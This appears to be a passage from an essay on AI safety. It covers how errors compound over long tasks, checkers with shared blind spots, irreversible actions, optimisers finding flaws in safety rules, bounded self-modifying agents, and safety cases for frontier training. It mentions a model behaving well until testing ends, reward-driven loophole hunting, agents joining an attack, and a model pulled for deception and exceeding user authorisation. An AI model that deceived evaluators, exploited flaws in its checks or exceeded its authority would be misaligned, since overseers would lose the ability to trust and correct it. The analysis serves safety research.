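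This limit applies to any system that people judge only by random tests, however it reasons. However, we may learn less from each test of a heuristic system. If a system's beliefs are consistent, its answer to one question limits what it can believe about related questions. A system with separate rules can pass a test in one wording and fail it in another. But consistency can also make tests less useful, because a consistent planner with a bad goal may have a reason to behave well until the tests are over.

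The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes a model trained for long tasks that, during limited use inside the company, failed in new ways that existing tests had not captured. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring of whole task runs before restoring limited access. Testing and correction worked as intended, but this depended on the company being able to recover from the first failures.

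### How small errors add up

Suppose a system has a 0.1% chance of making a serious error at each step of a task. The chance of at least one error in 1,000 steps is

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

Now suppose a checker independently catches 99% of these errors and someone corrects them before they do harm. The chance of an uncaught error is then 0.001% per step, and over 1,000 steps it is

1 − 0.99999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1%

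This supports Shah's view that a fallible system can stay on course if something keeps correcting it. But a longer task needs better checking, because with the same checker, the chance of an uncaught error is back to 63% after 100,000 steps.

A heuristic reasoner is more likely than a consistent one to make new mistakes at each step. A consistent reasoner would make no mistakes of inference, but it could start from a false belief. It would then go wrong whenever that belief mattered, so its errors would tend to cluster instead of building up at a steady rate.

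The 1% figure is too low if the checker has the same blind spots as the system. Suppose the checker misses every error of one type, which makes up a tenth of all errors, and catches 99% of the rest. The chance of an uncaught error in 1,000 steps rises to about 10%. A second checker with the same blind spot reduces this only to about 9.5%. If there were no shared blind spot and the two checkers' mistakes were independent, the chance would be 0.01%.

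Zhu gives a similar example about a plan with 20 parts, all of which have to work. If each part has a 99.9% chance of success, the plan has a 98% chance. But suppose the planners overlooked problems in three of the parts that reduce each one's chance to 80%. The plan's real chance is then 0.999¹⁷ × 0.8³, or about 50%, and asking more people to review it won't help if they overlook the same problems.

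Two AI systems trained on similar data may well share shortcuts, which makes one a poor check on the other. Two consistent reasoners can share blind spots too, because if they start from the same false premise, they will agree on whatever follows from it. Systems can also influence each other, as they did in July 2026 when hundreds of supposedly isolated agents joined the same attack.

### Errors that nobody can undo

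Catching an error doesn't help much if the damage is permanent. Suppose a system makes about one error in 1,000 steps, one error in 100 is irreversible, and the checker sees each action only after the system has taken it. Even if the checker catches every error, there is about a 1% chance of an irreversible error in 1,000 steps. If 1,000 copies of the system each take 1,000 steps, we should expect about ten irreversible errors.

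Checking every action beforehand would avoid this, but it slows the system down. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a compromise in which OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring raises a concern. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed a critical security boundary, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This could interrupt an attack that takes days, but it is too slow to stop an agent from deleting a database, which can take seconds.

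Consistent reasoners face this problem too, because whether anyone can undo an action depends on the world, not on how the agent reasons. A consistent reasoner could take extra care with irreversible actions, but only if it recognises them. It could be confident but wrong, like the overconfident robot in the off-switch game.

### Searching for the cases where a rule fails

A rule that is rarely wrong can still fail often if something searches for its mistakes. Suppose a safety rule gives its highest scores to a few terrible plans, which make up one in 10,000 of all plans. A system that picks a plan at random will pick one of them 0.01% of the time. But a planner that generates 10,000 plans at random and takes the one with the highest score will pick a terrible plan whenever its list includes one of them, which happens 63% of the time.

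The oscillator experiment was a real search of this kind, and so was the genetic algorithm that found far more severe contradictions in a chess program than random sampling did. Finding no errors in ordinary plans is therefore weak evidence about what a strong optimiser will find.

Dewey's plan has a good answer to the problem of loophole hunting. People seldom approve of it, so a system that had really learned to reason from people wouldn't do it. However, developers also train systems to get results, and whenever a loophole earns a reward, training makes the system more likely to look for others.

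This problem requires a flawed rule, but not a heuristic planner. A perfectly consistent maximiser would be the best at finding flaws in a heuristic safety check. A heuristic planner might miss many of them, though the oscillator shows that even a simple search can find a solution nobody intended.

### Agents that can change themselves

Self-modification could make errors grow. Everitt and colleagues (2016) showed that the ability to self-modify is harmless for a perfectly rational agent that foresees the consequences and judges them by its current utility function. In *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020) examine what happens when the agent is slightly imperfect.

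At each step, their agent chooses an action and the policy that will make its next choice. It receives a reward between 0 and 1 at every step and discounts future rewards by a factor of γ per step, so its total discounted reward is at most 1/(1 − γ), or 100 if γ is 0.99. The table gives the worst-case loss from step t onwards for four kinds of imperfection.

| Imperfection | What ε limits | Worst-case loss at step t | Grows over time? |
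|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect choices | How much total future reward the agent gives up, judged from the start | The smaller of ε/γᵗ⁻¹ and 1/(1 − γ) | Yes |
| Wrong utility function | The error in the value of each step | 2ε/(1 − γ) | No |
| Wrong beliefs | The error in the agent's probabilities for what it will observe next | 2/(1 − γ) − 2/(1 − γ(1 − ε)) | No |
| Too much discounting | Not applicable | Depends on the agent's discount factor and the correct one | No |

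The first loss can grow because of discounting. A loss of δ from step t onwards counts as only γᵗ⁻¹δ at the start. The agent may lose up to ε measured from the start, so δ can be as large as ε/γᵗ⁻¹.

Suppose γ is 0.99 and ε is 0.1. The agent could adopt a policy that works perfectly for 688 steps and gets no reward after that. Measured from the start, the loss is 0.99⁶⁸⁸ × 100, or just under 0.1, so the policy counts as acceptable. Someone who tried it on a copy for 500 steps would find nothing wrong with it.

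In the other three cases, the agent always makes the best choice according to its mistaken knowledge. It never changes itself in a way it expects to make things worse, so its losses don't grow, but they can still be large. If γ is 0.99, a belief error of 0.001 can cause a loss of about 18 out of 100, and a utility error of 0.1 can cause a loss of 20. An agent with the wrong utility function also has no reason of its own to correct it.

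Growing loss of this kind therefore does depend on imperfect choice, and a perfect maximiser would avoid it. This is some support for Zhu's worry about a limited system that approves a long series of changes to itself, but the result has several important assumptions:

- It describes the worst case, and Tětek and colleagues don't claim that every such agent would deteriorate this badly.
- The agent can make any change to itself at any time. The changes have no direct effect on the world, and the agent neither likes nor dislikes them for their own sake.
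- The agent is separate from its environment, and it discounts the future at a constant rate. By the agent's own initial measure, it never loses more than ε. The growing loss matters if people care more about the distant future than the agent does, perhaps because developers added discounting only to make the calculations manageable.
- Nobody can correct the agent's goals, knowledge or behaviour.

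The last assumption leaves out the correction that Shah relies on, so the theorem shows what could happen without it. Tětek and colleagues consider the result a reason for more research on corrigibility. They also leave open whether an agent that explicitly reasoned about its own limits would be more reluctant to change itself.

### Safety cases before training continues

In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation, in addition to good test results, before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from industries where failures can kill people.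 OpenAI calls full safety cases an aspiration, because each new level of capability adds complexity that makes it hard for them to meet the standards of aviation or nuclear power.

Some of the guidelines address the weaknesses of ordinary checking. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, reports that a second team member must write a dissenting report on flaws in the safety case, and that each senior reviewer can veto the run. Training should stop automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. Developers also need a plan to pause every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case. A dissenting report is most useful if its writer doesn't share the first team's blind spots, which is hard to guarantee within one company.

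In August, Help Net Security reported that OpenAI was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run to gather evidence from smaller ones. The smaller runs give useful evidence only if the large one behaves similarly, and OpenAI's remark about new complexity is a reason to doubt that it will.

OpenAI also cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after ordinary tests showed that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and more likely to go beyond what users had authorised. Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the decision in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He wasn't sure that OpenAI's safety-case proposal would be enough, but thought it would be far better than existing practice if the company carried it out in full. Tests can catch faults as common as Astra's, but a safety case also has to deal with faults too rare to appear in tests.

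OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. The company uses several layers of protection so that a failure in one need not lead to harm. If three layers each stop 90% of dangerous actions and fail independently, one dangerous action in 1,000 gets through, but if the same flaw defeats all three, the extra layers add no protection. OpenAI therefore has teams of its strongest models attack its security continuously, although these models may miss weaknesses that a later model finds.

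During training, OpenAI relies heavily on sandboxes and keeps its most advanced models off the live internet, because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. This isolation limits what a model can do whether it follows heuristics or a consistent plan. But customers want models that can use their files and online tools, so after release, safety depends more on the model's own behaviour, which is the hardest part of the safety case to support with tests.
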